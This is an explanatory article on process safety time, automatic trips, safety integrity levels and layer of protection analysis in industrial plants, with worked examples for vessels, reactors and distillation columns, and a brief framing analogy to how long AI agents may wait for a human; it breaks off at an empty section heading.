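# Process safety time and automatic trips in industrial plants, and what they imply for human response times to AI agents

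## How industrial plants stop dangerous failures

Process safety time is the interval between a failure in an industrial process and the hazardous event, such as a burst vessel or an overflowing tank, that follows if nothing prevents it. Engineers in refineries, chemical works and power stations estimate this interval to decide whether they can rely on a human operator to prevent the event or need an automatic shutdown, called a trip. People who deploy AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, must similarly decide how long an agent may wait for a person before something automatic has to stop it.

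A plant usually has several safeguards against a hazardous event. Engineers call them protection layers because each should be able to stop the event even if the others fail. *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations* (Gould, 2025) lists four in the order in which they should act: the ordinary control system, an alarm that prompts an operator to act, an automatic trip, and a relief valve. Each should act only when the one before it has failed to keep the process within its limits.

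### One vessel, four layers

A training case by an engineer at Honeywell, which makes control and safety systems, has all four. In *Safety Life Cycle per IEC / ISA 61511*, Goteti (2020) describes a vessel that normally runs at 3 bar and has a maximum allowable working pressure of 5 bar. The upset begins when the valve that controls the pressure sticks open and the pressure starts to climb. If it climbs far enough, the vessel may rupture and start a major fire, which Goteti assumes would kill one person.

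During normal operation, the basic process control system keeps the pressure at 3 bar. A sensor measures the pressure, and a controller compares the reading with this target and adjusts the control valve to correct any difference. This loop runs continuously and handles small disturbances, but it cannot control the pressure in this case because the loop itself has failed.

An alarm sounds at 3.5 bar. Someone in the control room has to notice it, work out what has gone wrong and respond, for example by closing another valve by hand. If nobody acts in time, the pressure reaches the trip set point of 3.75 bar, and a separate sensor and a separate shutdown valve take over automatically. If the pressure still reaches 4 bar, a mechanical relief valve opens. The pressure of the contents pushes it open against a spring and the excess escapes, so the valve needs no signal, computer or power supply.

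The four layers above are meant to prevent a release. Plants also have gas detectors, fire-fighting systems and emergency plans, but most of these limit the harm after a release has begun.

### What a trip consists of

The trip on Goteti's vessel is a safety instrumented function, a chain of equipment that protects against one hazardous event. The first of its three parts, the sensor, is a pressure transmitter. The second, the logic solver, is usually a dedicated safety computer or a set of relays. It compares the pressure reading with the trip set point and triggers a shutdown if the reading reaches it. The third, the final element, acts on the process. Here it is the shutdown valve, but for a hazardous machine it may be the contactor that cuts power to the motor. A large plant has many such functions, often sharing a logic solver, and their equipment together makes up the safety instrumented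 system.

The chain is meant to bring the process to a safe state, in which the hazardous event can no longer occur. The safe state depends on the source of the danger. Goteti's vessel is safe once the shutdown valve has cut off the flow that was raising the pressure. In a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling them, heat raises the pressure. *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) Participant Training*, from the engineering firm Kenexis, describes a trip that stops this heat by shutting off the reboiler, the heater at the column's base. The trip has three pressure sensors, any two of which can trigger it, and two valves, either of which can stop the heat.

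Designers also have to choose what happens when the safety equipment itself loses power. Goteti's shutdown valve is "de-energize to trip", meaning that an electrical signal holds it open and the logic solver closes it by removing the signal. A cut cable or dead power supply therefore also closes the valve. This keeps the vessel safe but causes an occasional spurious trip, which is a shutdown when there is no real danger.

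### The standards and the scale of reliability

Two International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standards govern this equipment. IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry, and manufacturers follow it when they develop sensors, logic solvers and valves for safety use. IEC 61511 applies the same principles to the process industries, for companies that own plants and the designers and integrators who assemble their safety systems. Its first part, *Functional safety* (2016), applies to makers of chemicals, paper, medicines and food, oil and gas companies, and non-nuclear power stations, among others. This second edition replaced the 2003 original, and IEC amended it in 2017. The United States has an almost identical version, ISA 61511.

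IEC 61511 leaves each company to work out how reliable the trip on a given vessel must be, based on the hazard, the other layers of protection in place and the risk the company is prepared to tolerate. The two standards provide a common scale for expressing that reliability, and neither overrides national law.

The scale starts from the demand, an occasion on which a safeguard has to act. On Goteti's vessel, every climb past 3.75 bar is a demand on the trip. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the safeguard does not work when such an occasion arises, and the risk reduction factor is that number turned upside down. A trip that fails on one demand in a hundred has a probability of failure on demand of 0.01 and a risk reduction factor of 100, because it lets through one upset in a hundred. Safety integrity levels, or SILs, divide the range into four bands. The 61508 Association's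 *SIL Calculations* (2024), from a cross-industry group that promotes correct use of the standards, gives the limits:

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to just under 0.1 | over 10, up to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to just under 0.01 | over 100, up to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to just under 0.001 | over 1,000, up to 10,000 |
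| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to just under 0.0001 | over 10,000, up to 100,000 |

Process plants generally avoid safety integrity level (SIL) 4. *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017), from the process-safety consultancy Primatech, reports a prevailing view that SIL 4 is too hard to achieve and maintain in this sector. A SIL applies to the whole safety function, from sensor to final element, so an excellent logic solver cannot make up for a poor valve.

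Probability of failure per demand is a sensible measure only for equipment that rarely has to act. Goteti puts the limit of "low demand" at one demand a year. For functions that act more often, or that keep the process safe continuously, engineers count dangerous failures per hour instead. Most trips in process plants are low-demand functions.

### Multiplying the layers

Most companies use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide how good a trip has to be. Several chemical companies developed the method internally and began to publish their versions in 1997, and a textbook followed in 2001. Two of the textbook's principal authors have since co-written a review of how industry uses the method, *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026). The review estimates that engineers have probably carried out several million of these analyses.

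The idea behind it is that a serious accident needs an initial failure and then the failure of every layer that should have caught it. The analyst estimates how often the initial failure happens and multiplies by the probability of failure on demand of each layer:

frequency of the hazardous event = initiating frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

where PFD stands for probability of failure on demand. In Goteti's case the pressure control fails about once in ten years, a frequency of 0.1 a year. The relief valve fails on one demand in a hundred. With the relief valve alone, the vessel would rupture 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or once in a thousand years. The company's limit for an event that kills one person is once in 100,000 years. That leaves a gap of a factor of 100, and the trip has to fill it:

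0.1 per year × 0.01 (trip) × 0.01 (relief valve) = 0.00001 per year

Goteti accordingly specifies a SIL 2 trip and credits it with 0.01, the weak end of its band.

The hard part of this calculation is getting the inputs right, including the relief valve's probability of failure. Many relief valves have a block valve on one side or the other so that maintenance crews can isolate them, and a crew can leave it shut by mistake. Bridges and colleagues report that companies checking their own sites found block valves wrongly closed in 1 to 4 percent of cases, even where a tag certified that somebody had sealed them open. The committee that wrote the industry's guidance responded by setting the probability of failure for such relief valves at 0.1 until a site can demonstrate better control. With 0.1 in place of 0.01, Goteti's vessel would rupture once in 10,000 years, ten times as often as the company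 allows.

Bridges and colleagues argue that any single input may be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and that a calculated risk below one in 10,000 a year is "meaningless and not supportable". Their evidence comes from nuclear power, where licensing calculations put the risk of a core meltdown at one in a million per reactor per year. They count five published meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years of operation, more than 500 times the calculated rate. The comparison is rough because it combines reactors of very different designs, but an error that large is hard to dismiss. Goteti's figure of once in 100,000 years is therefore more useful for comparing designs than as a forecast.

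### Why the layers must be independent

Multiplying probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, as two coin tosses are. IEC defines failures as dependent when the chance that both happen is greater than the product of their separate chances. If two safeguards each fail on one demand in a hundred and are independent, both fail together on one demand in 10,000. But if a tenth of each one's failures come from a cause they share, such as a common power supply or the same technician's faulty calibration, they fail together on slightly more than one demand in 1,000, which is about eleven times the rate calculated by multiplying.

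The alarm on Goteti's vessel, for example, is left out of the multiplication above because it is part of the same pressure controller whose failure starts the upset. A trained operator answering an alarm is normally assigned a probability of failure on demand of 0.1. But if this controller's sensor reads too low, the controller opens the valve to raise the pressure, and the alarm does not sound because it uses the same false reading. Under a rule in the Kenexis training material, no equipment from a control loop counts as protection when that loop's failure starts the event.

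If the alarm had its own sensor and the operator had a separate way to stop the flow, the plant could credit the operator with a 0.1 probability of failure. That would reduce the frequency to once in 10,000 years without the trip, and the trip would need a risk reduction factor of only 10 instead of 100. The credit a plant gives an operator therefore determines how reliable its automatic protection must be, and too much credit leaves the trip too weak.

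For the same reason, Gould requires the safety instrumented system to share no sensors, logic or final elements with the control system. IEC 61511 is slightly more permissive and lets a plant count the control system itself as a protection layer. According to Primatech, the 2016 edition limits the risk reduction factor claimed for that layer to 10 unless the plant designs and manages it to the full standard. If the control system caused the upset, an ordinary control system can supply at most one layer, which must be separate from the part that failed. A backup controller running in parallel with the main one does not count as separate, because one fault can disable both.

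People can share causes of failure too. A second operator on the same shift hears the same alarms, has had the same training and is probably busy with the same emergency. Analysts sometimes count both operators as separate layers, but Bridges and colleagues say a work group may appear only once in the analysis of any one scenario. They also describe companies that count a single trip with two sensors and two valves as two separate trips. This improves the calculated result, even though both supposed trips depend on the same logic solver. When layers depend on one another, they say, the analyst must replace the simple multiplication with fault trees or event trees, which take more work but can represent a shared cause explicitly.

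### Acting in time

A protection layer must be fast enough as well as independent and reliable. AIChE's *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, an entry in the glossary of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, requires that a layer be capable of preventing the undesired outcome, and lists functionality among seven attributes it must have. Primatech explains functionality as including an effective response within the time required. The multiplication does not check this, because the analyst enters 0.01 for a trip whether it takes one second or one minute to act. The analyst has to establish separately that the trip is fast enough. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 added a definition of process safety time, against which the analyst can compare the trip's response time.

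Goteti does not state how quickly the pressure rises, but two assumed rates show how much it affects the time available to respond. At a quarter of a bar per minute, the operator has one minute between the alarm at 3.5 bar and the trip at 3.75 bar. If the relief valve also fails, the trip system then has five minutes to act before the vessel reaches its 5 bar limit. At a quarter of a bar per second, the operator has one second and the trip system has five. A shutdown valve that needs ten seconds to close would be too slow at the faster rate, even if it worked in 999 of 1,000 tests. The vessel would probably survive some way past 5 bar, since Bridges and colleagues would not expect a sound vessel to rupture below three or four times its maximum allowable working pressure, but the design is meant to keep the pressure within the limit.

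## What process safety time measures, and when the clock starts

The process safety time of Goteti's vessel is eight minutes, counted from when the control valve fails. The pressure then rises by a quarter of a bar per minute, so it takes three minutes to climb from 3 bar to the trip set point of 3.75 bar. That leaves the trip five minutes to act.

IEC 61511 defines process safety time as running from "a failure occurring in the process or the basic process control system" to the hazardous event, assuming that the safety instrumented function does not act. Primatech reports that a note to the definition describes the interval as a property of the process only. A faster shutdown valve or a different trip set point would therefore not change the eight minutes on Goteti's vessel. A larger vessel or a lower flow into it would lengthen the interval, because the pressure would climb more slowly.

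One vessel can have several process safety times. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) defines the interval for a specific scenario in which no safeguard acts. If the control valve stuck half open instead of fully open, the pressure would rise more slowly and the interval would be longer. *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from EEMUA, an association of engineering equipment users, adds that the safety system should respond quickly enough under worst-case conditions. The designer therefore needs the interval for the failure that leads fastest to a given hazardous event.

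### From guidance to requirement

The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 gave the term a minor role in part 2, which is non-binding guidance. The Bureau of Indian Standards reprinted that part unchanged as *IS/IEC 61511-2* (2008). The definition is almost word for word the current one, but it appears in a passage about diagnostics, the automatic tests that detect faults in the safety equipment. The passage covers safety functions that work continuously and are the only layer of protection. For these, the time between diagnostic tests plus the time needed to reach a safe state should be less than the process safety time. If a test runs every ten seconds and a shutdown takes five, a fault that appears just after one test may leave the plant unsafe for almost fifteen seconds, so the process safety time has to be longer than that.

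Starting the clock at the failure suits this purpose, because a diagnostic test looks for the fault itself and may find it before any pressure or temperature has changed. Most trips cannot detect the fault itself. The one on Goteti's vessel responds to the high pressure that a stuck valve causes. The 2003 guidance also describes a trip of this kind, which must close a valve within five seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 100 bar. Those five seconds start when the pressure reaches that set point, however long ago the original failure happened.

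The 2016 edition moved the definition into part 1, which contains the requirements for complying with the standard. It also defined "hazardous event" for the first time, although Primatech points out that the term had appeared throughout the first edition. Under clause 10.3.2, a company must now specify how quickly each safety instrumented function has to respond "to bring the process to a safe state within the process safety time". This response time is one of 29 items in the safety requirements specification, which designers use to learn what the safety system has to do.

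Ed Marszal, who runs the consultancy Kenexis and sits on the IEC 61511 committee, discussed this clause in a podcast recorded in January 2025. He thinks the process safety time is the wrong limit for the equipment, because much of it passes before a trip can begin to act.

### Time to trip and available response time

Gould deals with this by dividing the process safety time at the trip set point:

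process safety time = time to trip + available response time

The time to trip runs from the initial failure until the process reaches the trip set point. The available response time runs from then until the hazardous event. On Goteti's vessel, the time to trip is three minutes and the available response time is five. The combined response time of the sensor, logic solver and valve must fit within those five minutes.

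The designer can move the dividing point by changing the trip set point. Of the same eight-minute total, the trip would have six minutes to act at 3.5 bar but only two at 4.5 bar. The Bureau of Indian Standards text advises placing the set point outside the normal operating range but below the hazardous value, with an allowance for system response and measurement accuracy. A set point closer to normal operation gives the equipment more time but makes spurious trips more likely.

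### A reactor that loses its coolant

Marszal illustrates the problem with a chemical reactor. The reaction gives off heat, and a pump circulates coolant to remove it. If the contents get too hot they begin to decompose, which releases more heat and speeds up the decomposition. The pressure then rises past the maximum that the vessel can safely hold, and the vessel ruptures. To prevent this, a trip measures the temperature and opens a valve to inject a "kill agent", a chemical that stops the reaction. The sequence runs as follows:

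1. The coolant pump fails, and the process safety time begins.
2. The coolant slows down. Momentum, and perhaps gravity, keep it moving for a while.
3. Heat builds up in the reactor. The temperature starts to rise but is still within its normal range.
4. The temperature leaves the normal range and eventually reaches the trip set point.
5. The sensor catches up. The thermocouple that measures the temperature sits inside a thermowell, a metal sleeve that separates it from the contents of the reactor, and the sleeve has to warm up before the reading reaches the set point.
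6. The logic solver receives the high reading and opens the valve. If the kill agent arrives too late, the vessel ruptures.

The first four steps may take minutes, and the trip cannot act during any of them, or during the fifth, because its sensor still reads below the trip value. Marszal advises discarding all of this time when deciding how fast the equipment must be. He calls the remaining time, from when the sensor reads the trip value until the rupture, the maximum equipment response time (MERT).

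This is slightly shorter than the available response time in Gould's equation, which starts when the process itself reaches the set point. The difference is the sensor's delay. Gould gives 5 to 40 seconds as a typical delay for a thermowell, which can matter when the available response time is only a minute or two.

### Four places to start the clock

Marszal complains that people use "process safety time" in different ways, and published definitions do differ. Akintoye and Harrow quote the standard's definition, then rephrase it as the time available after someone has observed that the process is out of control. Their calculations start at the alarm set point. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, starts at the trip set point because the initiating event "may be indeterminate". A heat exchanger that clogs over several months, for example, has no obvious moment of failure. Gould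 uses "process safety time" only for the whole interval and calls the part after the trip set point "IPF-ST" (independent protective function safety time).

A single document can use both starting points. *The Importance of Time*, an article from the chipmaker Analog Devices, quotes a definition that starts the clock at the failure. But in its worked example of a motor that runs too fast, the clock starts only when the motor exceeds its speed limit.

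The choice of starting point matters more in some processes than in others. In one case that Akintoye and Harrow simulated, the loss of refrigerant heats the gas leaving a compressor from 62°C towards a limit of 120°C, and they start the clock at 80°C. In another, a closed valve raises the pressure in a distillation column from 0.6 bar towards a limit of 5.3 bar, and they start the clock at 0.9 bar. If the temperature and pressure rose steadily from the moment of failure, starting the clock at these points instead of at the failure would leave out 31 percent of the compressor's process safety time but only 6 percent of the column's.

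An invented timeline for Marszal's reactor shows how a mistake can happen. The pump fails at 0 seconds. The temperature reaches the alarm set point at 300 seconds and the trip set point at 480. The thermowell takes 30 seconds to warm up, so the sensor reads the trip value at 510 seconds. Without a trip, the vessel ruptures at 600 seconds.

Suppose that the electronics need 2 seconds after the sensor reads the trip value, and that the injection system needs another 100 to deliver enough kill agent. The equipment's response time is then 102 seconds. It finishes at 612 seconds, which is 12 seconds after the rupture. An engineer who compares the 102 seconds with each version of the limit would get these results:

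| Start of the clock | Where it is used | Time until rupture | Does 102 seconds appear fast enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump fails (0 s) | IEC 61511 | 600 s | Yes |
| Alarm set point (300 s) | Akintoye and Harrow | 300 s | Yes |
| Trip set point (480 s) | Dearden; Gould's IPF-ST | 120 s | Yes |
| Sensor reads trip value (510 s) | Marszal's MERT | 90 s | No |

Only the last comparison gives the right answer, because the 102-second response time and the limit both start when the sensor reads the trip value. The other limits would also show that the trip is 12 seconds late if the engineer started the response time at the same point as the limit. Counted from the trip set point, the response takes 132 seconds, including the thermowell's 30-second delay, and the limit is 120 seconds. Counted from the pump failure, the response takes 612 seconds and the limit is 600.

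Dearden and Gould avoid the mistake in the third row because both include the sensor's delay in the response time. An engineer can make this mistake by taking a limit from one source and a response time from another without checking that both are measured from the same event. An engineer applying Clause 10.3.2 could do the same. The clause is sound if the engineer counts all the time from the failure to the safe state, and the note to the definition supports this reading because it requires the safety function to detect the failure and complete its action in time. But someone who has only the equipment's own response time will naturally compare 102 seconds with 600.

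The opposite mistake, counting the thermowell's delay twice, is less harmful. Suppose the injection took 70 seconds, so that the trip finished at 582 seconds and saved the vessel. The equipment would need 72 of its 90 seconds. An engineer who subtracted the delay from the limit and then also added it to the response time would compare 102 seconds with 90 and reject the design. The plant might then buy faster equipment than it needed, or lower the set point and have more spurious trips.

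A safety margin does not reliably reveal the error of starting the clock too early. Dearden cites a common rule of thumb that the response time should be less than half the process safety time. The 102-second response time meets this rule if the engineer starts the clock at the pump failure or the alarm, even though the trip is too slow. It fails the rule if the clock starts at the trip set point, because half of that interval is only 60 seconds.

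Software can make the wrong comparison look correct. *Verifying SIF Response Time* (Cenosco, 2024), a manual page for a program that manages safety equipment, describes a check that adds up the response times of the sensor, logic solver and final element. If the total is below the process safety time the user entered, the program displays a green tick. An engineer who entered 600 seconds for this reactor and left out the thermowell's delay would get the tick. *Impacts of Process Safety Time on Layer of Protection Analysis* (Barnard and Creel, 2015) notes that companies often defer estimating process safety time and specifying response times. The person who finally chooses the valve may therefore have no easy way to find out from what point an old figure was measured.

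For a human operator, it makes sense to start the clock at the alarm, because the operator may not know about the pump failure until the alarm sounds. In this example, the operator then has 180 seconds before the temperature reaches the trip set point and 300 seconds before the rupture. Using 600 seconds would be as misleading for the operator as it is for the trip.

### When the clock stops

The standards also differ on when the interval ends. IEC 61511 ends it at the hazardous event. According to Analog Devices, IEC 61508 ends it at the time "by which action has to be completed" to prevent the event. These two times can differ because a process does not always respond immediately once the safety equipment has finished acting.

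If the reactor's temperature continued to rise for 20 seconds after the last of the kill agent went in, the injection would have to finish by 580 seconds, and the equipment would have 70 seconds to respond instead of 90. The process safety time would be 580 seconds under IEC 61508 and 600 under IEC 61511. The note in IEC 61511 tells engineers to allow for any process lag, such as the cooling of a vessel, but someone who reads only the definition could miss it. Marszal explains this lag as the delay before the trip can act. His reactor could also have a lag after the trip acts, and the engineer has to subtract both.

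ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has a similar measure called the fault tolerant time interval. Analog Devices compares it to process safety time and distinguishes it from the fault handling time interval, the time the vehicle's safety system takes to detect a fault and reach a safe state.

Engineers seldom know exactly when a vessel would rupture, so they usually stop the clock earlier. Akintoye and Harrow stop it at the equipment's design limit because the true point of failure may be very uncertain. Gould also uses the design limit for pressure and temperature, but for liquid level stops the clock when the vessel is completely full or empty. For a pressure vessel, stopping at the design limit tends to underestimate the interval, which is safer than overestimating it.

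### The next edition of IEC 61511

Marszal says the IEC 61511 committee intends to introduce the maximum equipment response time in the standard's next edition. He recalls a serious discussion of it at a committee meeting in Houston in late 2024, and says other standards, including IEC's machinery standard, already use the concept.

Marszal gives conflicting accounts of what will happen to the term "process safety time". He says that the committee "had to abandon" it, then almost immediately adds that the committee won't get rid of it because so many people use it. Both could be true, because he later says that the new term will replace the old one in clause 10.3.2's requirement for response times. The standard could then keep its definition of process safety time while requiring equipment to meet the shorter limit. This is an interpretation of an unfinished proposal, which Marszal expected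 the committee to discuss further.

The change would remove the mismatch that makes the reactor's trip appear fast enough, because the limit and the equipment's response time would both be measured from the moment the sensor reads the trip value. To find that moment, engineers would still have to work out how the process behaves after the failure, including the delay in the sensor. They could also still confuse the terms. Later in the same episode, Marszal himself refers to "the MERT or the process safety time" as though either could supply the figure.

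The third edition does not appear to have come out yet. Marszal hoped it would be published in 2026, which is also IEC's stability date for part 1, the date until which its contents will stay unchanged. IEC (2026) sells a product called "IEC 61511:2026", but it is a bundle of existing documents, and its part 1 is still the 2016 edition with the 2017 amendment. *MT 61511*, a page by the standards seller iTeh on the team that maintains IEC 61511, also lists only the 2016 editions of the three main parts. Companies that follow IEC 61511 therefore still have to specify response times against a process safety time that starts at the initial failure.

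## Estimating process safety time by hand and by simulation

A company needs to estimate the process safety time before it can specify a response time. It can rarely measure the process safety time by experiment, because that would mean letting the accident happen. Roche and Summers, in *Are Your Safeguards Fast Enough to Be Effective?*, list four ways of estimating it, from basic to advanced: expert judgement, extrapolation, mass and energy balances, and modelling from first principles. An engineer can often do the balances by hand, but the modelling usually requires a computer simulation of the plant.

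### A gap divided by a rate

The simplest calculation divides the distance the process still has to travel by its speed. Akintoye and Harrow use this formula:

time available = (hazardous value − set point) ÷ rate of change

The calculation gives the time an operator has if it uses the alarm set point, and the available response time if it uses the trip set point. For Goteti's vessel, the available response time is (5 − 3.75) ÷ 0.25, or five minutes.

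Most of the work is in finding the rate. Akintoye and Harrow estimate it from the flow of material or energy through the equipment. Suppose a valve feeding gas into a 10-cubic-metre vessel fails open. The trip is set at 45 bar, and the design limit is 50 bar. Each cubic metre of gas, measured at atmospheric pressure, raises the vessel's pressure by about 0.1 bar. If 5 more cubic metres enter than leave each second, the pressure rises by 0.5 bar per second, and the trip has (50 − 45) ÷ 0.5 = 10 seconds to stop the rise.

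In *Process Safety Time (PST)*, a conference presentation from Chevron Thailand, Soponpalarom (2026) does the same calculation with quantities of gas. The vessel can take another 50 cubic metres between the two pressures, and dividing that by a net inflow of 5 cubic metres per second again gives 10 seconds. Soponpalarom uses the largest credible net inflow. One way to estimate it is to assume that the valve has failed fully open while the outlet carries only its lowest recorded flow.

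Even this calculation can overestimate the time available. It assumes the gas stays at one temperature, but compression heats it. If natural gas has no time to lose that heat, its pressure rises about 1.3 times as fast, and the time falls from ten seconds to about eight.

### Using the design limit as the end point

The formula also needs a hazardous value, and engineers usually use the design limit. This can make the estimate much shorter. If Goteti's vessel burst at 15 bar, three times its maximum allowable working pressure, the pressure would take 45 minutes to rise from the trip set point to bursting, compared with five minutes to reach the design limit.

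That much caution can be reasonable, because a gasket may leak long before the steel gives way, and a corroded vessel may not have its original strength. But it can also lead a plant to decide that an operator has too little time when they would have had enough.

Measuring process safety time up to the design limit can, however, overestimate the time available. Akintoye and Harrow's method allows for a different end point, the moment after which nobody can reliably prevent the hazard. In a self-heating reactor, this moment can come while the pressure is still well below the design limit, because the reaction has become too fast for any coolant or kill agent to stop.

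### When the rate changes

Dividing by a single rate works only if the rate stays roughly constant or the engineer uses the highest rate that will occur. In distillation columns, the rate often changes. *Assessment of Operators' Response Time on Safe Operation of Distillation Columns* (Mukharror, Harun and colleagues, 2021) simulated failures in two columns at a Malaysian refinery. At each column, a condenser turns vapour from the top into liquid, which collects in a drum. A pump returns some or all of this liquid to the column as reflux.

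In the smaller of the two case studies, a valve closed and stopped the reflux. The condenser kept working and liquid built up in the drum, so the pressure rose fairly slowly at first. Once the drum was full, the pressure rose rapidly. It reached the high-pressure trip at 24.5 bar eight or nine minutes after the failure, and the relief valves opened at 25.3 bar about a minute later. An engineer who extrapolated from the first few minutes would have estimated a much longer time to reach these pressures.

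The same failure in the other column raised the pressure by only about 0.4 bar before the rise stopped, because the condenser was large enough to handle all the vapour. Extrapolating from the initial rise would have wrongly predicted an overpressure.

One failure can also cause several problems, each with its own process safety time. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Taking safety to the next level*, by two engineers at the process-technology company UOP, describes a simulated column in which someone closes an isolation valve by mistake and cuts off the reflux. The drum at the top fills after 3.5 minutes and overflows through the vapour line. With no reflux coming down the column, the liquid at the bottom runs out 7.5 minutes after the drum fills. The pressure rises almost enough to open the relief valve. A calculation for pressure alone would have missed the overflow and the loss of liquid.

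### Reactions that heat themselves

A constant rate can be badly wrong for a runaway reaction. Because the reaction speeds up as it gets hotter, every degree of temperature rise takes less time than the one before. Chemical engineers estimate the time left with the adiabatic time to maximum rate. "Adiabatic" means that no heat escapes, which is roughly the situation in a large reactor that has lost its cooling. ASTM's *Calculation of Hazard Potential Figures of Merit for Thermally Unstable Materials* (2015), from the American standards body, gives the formula:

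time to maximum rate = c·R·T² ÷ (q·E)

Here c is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of the material by one kelvin, T is the starting temperature in kelvin, q is the heat each kilogram gives off per second at that temperature, and R is the gas constant (8.314 J/mol·K). The activation energy, E, determines how steeply the reaction speeds up as the material warms.

Take a mixture at 400 K (127°C) with c = 1,800 J/kg·K, q = 10 W/kg and E = 100 kJ/mol:

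1,800 × 8.314 × 400² ÷ (10 × 100,000) ≈ 2,390 seconds, or about 40 minutes

At first the mixture warms at q ÷ c, or 0.0056 K per second, which is a third of a degree per minute. If that rate held, a 100 K rise would take about five hours.

The formula is easier to understand if R·T² ÷ E is worked out separately. In this example it is 13.3 K, the temperature rise that multiplies the reaction rate by about 2.7. The time to maximum rate is simply how long the mixture would take to warm by 13.3 K at its initial rate. Allowing for the acceleration, the time to warm by any amount ΔT is 40 minutes × (1 − e^(−ΔT/13.3)), which gives these figures:

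| Temperature rise | Time at the initial rate | Time with acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 10 K | 30 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 20 K | 1 hour | 31 minutes |
| 50 K | 2.5 hours | 39 minutes |
| 100 K | 5 hours | 40 minutes |

A trip set at 420 K, 20 K above the starting temperature, would therefore leave about nine minutes before the mixture reached 500 K. At the initial rate, this would take four hours. The mixture spends nearly all of those nine minutes heating through the first 30 K, to 450 K, so the time available is almost the same whether the vessel fails at 450 K or 500 K.

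The starting temperature matters just as much. The same mixture at 355 K (82°C) would need about 24 hours to reach its maximum rate. *Thermal Hazard Evaluation of Tert-Butyl Peroxy-3,5,5-trimethylhexanoate (TBPTMH) Mixed with Acid-Alkali* explains that chemical engineers usually look for the temperatures at which the time to maximum rate is 8 and 24 hours, because that time indicates how long people have to take protective measures. In an ASTM example, a material that gives off 200 W/kg at 400 K reaches its maximum rate in 91 seconds, which ASTM calls unacceptable for most processes.

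These numbers are less exact than they look. The formula simplifies how reaction rate depends on temperature, and without that simplification the 40 minutes would be nearly 43. A larger uncertainty comes from treating the reaction as "zeroth order", meaning that it does not slow down as it uses up the starting material. For many reactions this makes the estimate too short, which is safe. But some reactions produce substances that speed them up, and a measurement taken at the start can then give a dangerously long estimate.

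In *Zero-order versus intrinsic kinetics*, Vernières-Hassimi, Dakkoune and colleagues (2017) tested the simplification on hydrogen peroxide decomposed in a small calorimeter, with and without copper sulphate. The zeroth-order time could differ significantly from the time given by a full model of the reaction, by an amount that depended on the concentrations and on how fast the instrument heated the sample. They therefore advise repeating the test at several heating rates when better data are missing.

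ASTM also advises caution when extrapolating results below the measured temperatures. If a laboratory measured q at 430 K and the engineer needed it at 400 K, an activation energy of 120 kJ/mol instead of 100 would lower the estimated q by about a third. The current edition (ASTM, 2024) still says the figures are for comparing materials and should not be used to predict actual performance. The time to maximum rate is good evidence that a reaction leaves minutes rather than hours, but it is not precise enough to show whether a trip had 38 minutes to spare or 35.

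### What a dynamic simulation does

A dynamic simulation recalculates the rate at every time step instead of using a single rate throughout. For each vessel, the program calculates the change in material and energy as what enters minus what leaves, plus or minus what reactions add or remove. The contents and temperature determine the pressure, the pressures determine the flows between vessels, and those flows determine the contents at the next step.

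Berdouzi, Villemur and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Simulation for Risk Analysis*, describe a procedure for using such a model to study failures:

1. Model the process in its steady state, under normal operating conditions.
2. Enter the size of every vessel and other item that holds material. A steady-state model can do without these sizes because nothing accumulates in it.
3. Add the controllers and relief valves.
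4. Introduce a failure, such as a loss of cooling.
5. Run the model and read off when the temperature or pressure reaches each threshold.

They applied it to a 100-litre reactor in which hydrogen peroxide oxidises sodium thiosulphate. Before the simulation, they measured the heat of the reaction in a calorimeter and got a value 2.2 percent above the published one. Both the model and the hand formula depend on such measurements.

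Gould insists that the analysis in step 4 take no credit for favourable control action, because the safety function has to work even when the control system does nothing. When he simulated a refinery's steam system, he therefore left a control valve fixed in position when it should have opened to help. This also avoided the problem that designers cannot verify the controllers' tuning in advance, because engineers do not settle it until they commission the plant.

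The model should, however, include unhelpful control action. In one of the Malaysian columns, the controller reduced the reflux as the liquid in the drum fell. Mukharror and colleagues think this is one reason why a loss of cooling water opened that column's relief valves in about five minutes, compared with just under nine for the other column.

Protective actions probably lengthened both of those times too. The simulated trip cut off steam to one of each column's three heaters before the relief valves opened, and in the nine-minute case a valve to the flare was already letting gas out. Process safety time excludes the effect of the trip, and without it the relief valves would have opened sooner.

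### From single units to whole plants

Much of this work follows the chemical engineer William Luyben, who published simulations of emergencies in 2012. According to Berdouzi and colleagues, he modelled five processes and introduced heat-transfer failures, including a complete loss of cooling and a 50 percent drop in the heat-transfer coefficient, a measure of how readily heat passes through an exchanger. For each process, he recorded how long the important variables took to reach their critical limits, which he called the safety response time.

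Luyben's partial failures are a useful addition to the usual list of stuck valves and stopped pumps. An exchanger that has lost half its performance still removes some heat, and the amount changes as the process gets hotter, so a single rate of change does not describe the failure well. Exchanger details also matter in a complete failure. Ordinary column models treat heat transfer in the condenser and reboiler as instantaneous, which is adequate for designing controls. But pressure and temperature can rise within seconds after a loss of cooling water, so a model that omits the exchangers' own delays may get the response time wrong.

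Simulations can also follow a disturbance from one piece of equipment to the next. *Deviation propagation analysis along a cumene process by using dynamic simulations* (Murillo, Berdouzi and colleagues, 2018) models a reactor and three distillation columns that make cumene, an industrial chemical. The simulated disturbances were changes in the feed, reduced coolant flow and cooler heating steam. The second column sends unused benzene back to the reactor, so a fault in that column changes what enters the reactor, which in turn changes what enters the columns. A hand calculation for one vessel would have to assume what flows into that vessel.

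AIChE's 2020 article *Use Dynamic Analysis to Determine Time to Consequence* applies the method to a plant that liquefies natural gas. It uses "time to consequence", another name for process safety time, to mean the maximum time the safety system has to sense the problem and move its valves. The article also notes that engineers can reuse a large dynamic model throughout a project to check the controls, support the start-up and find faults, which spreads the cost of building it.

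### The xylene column study

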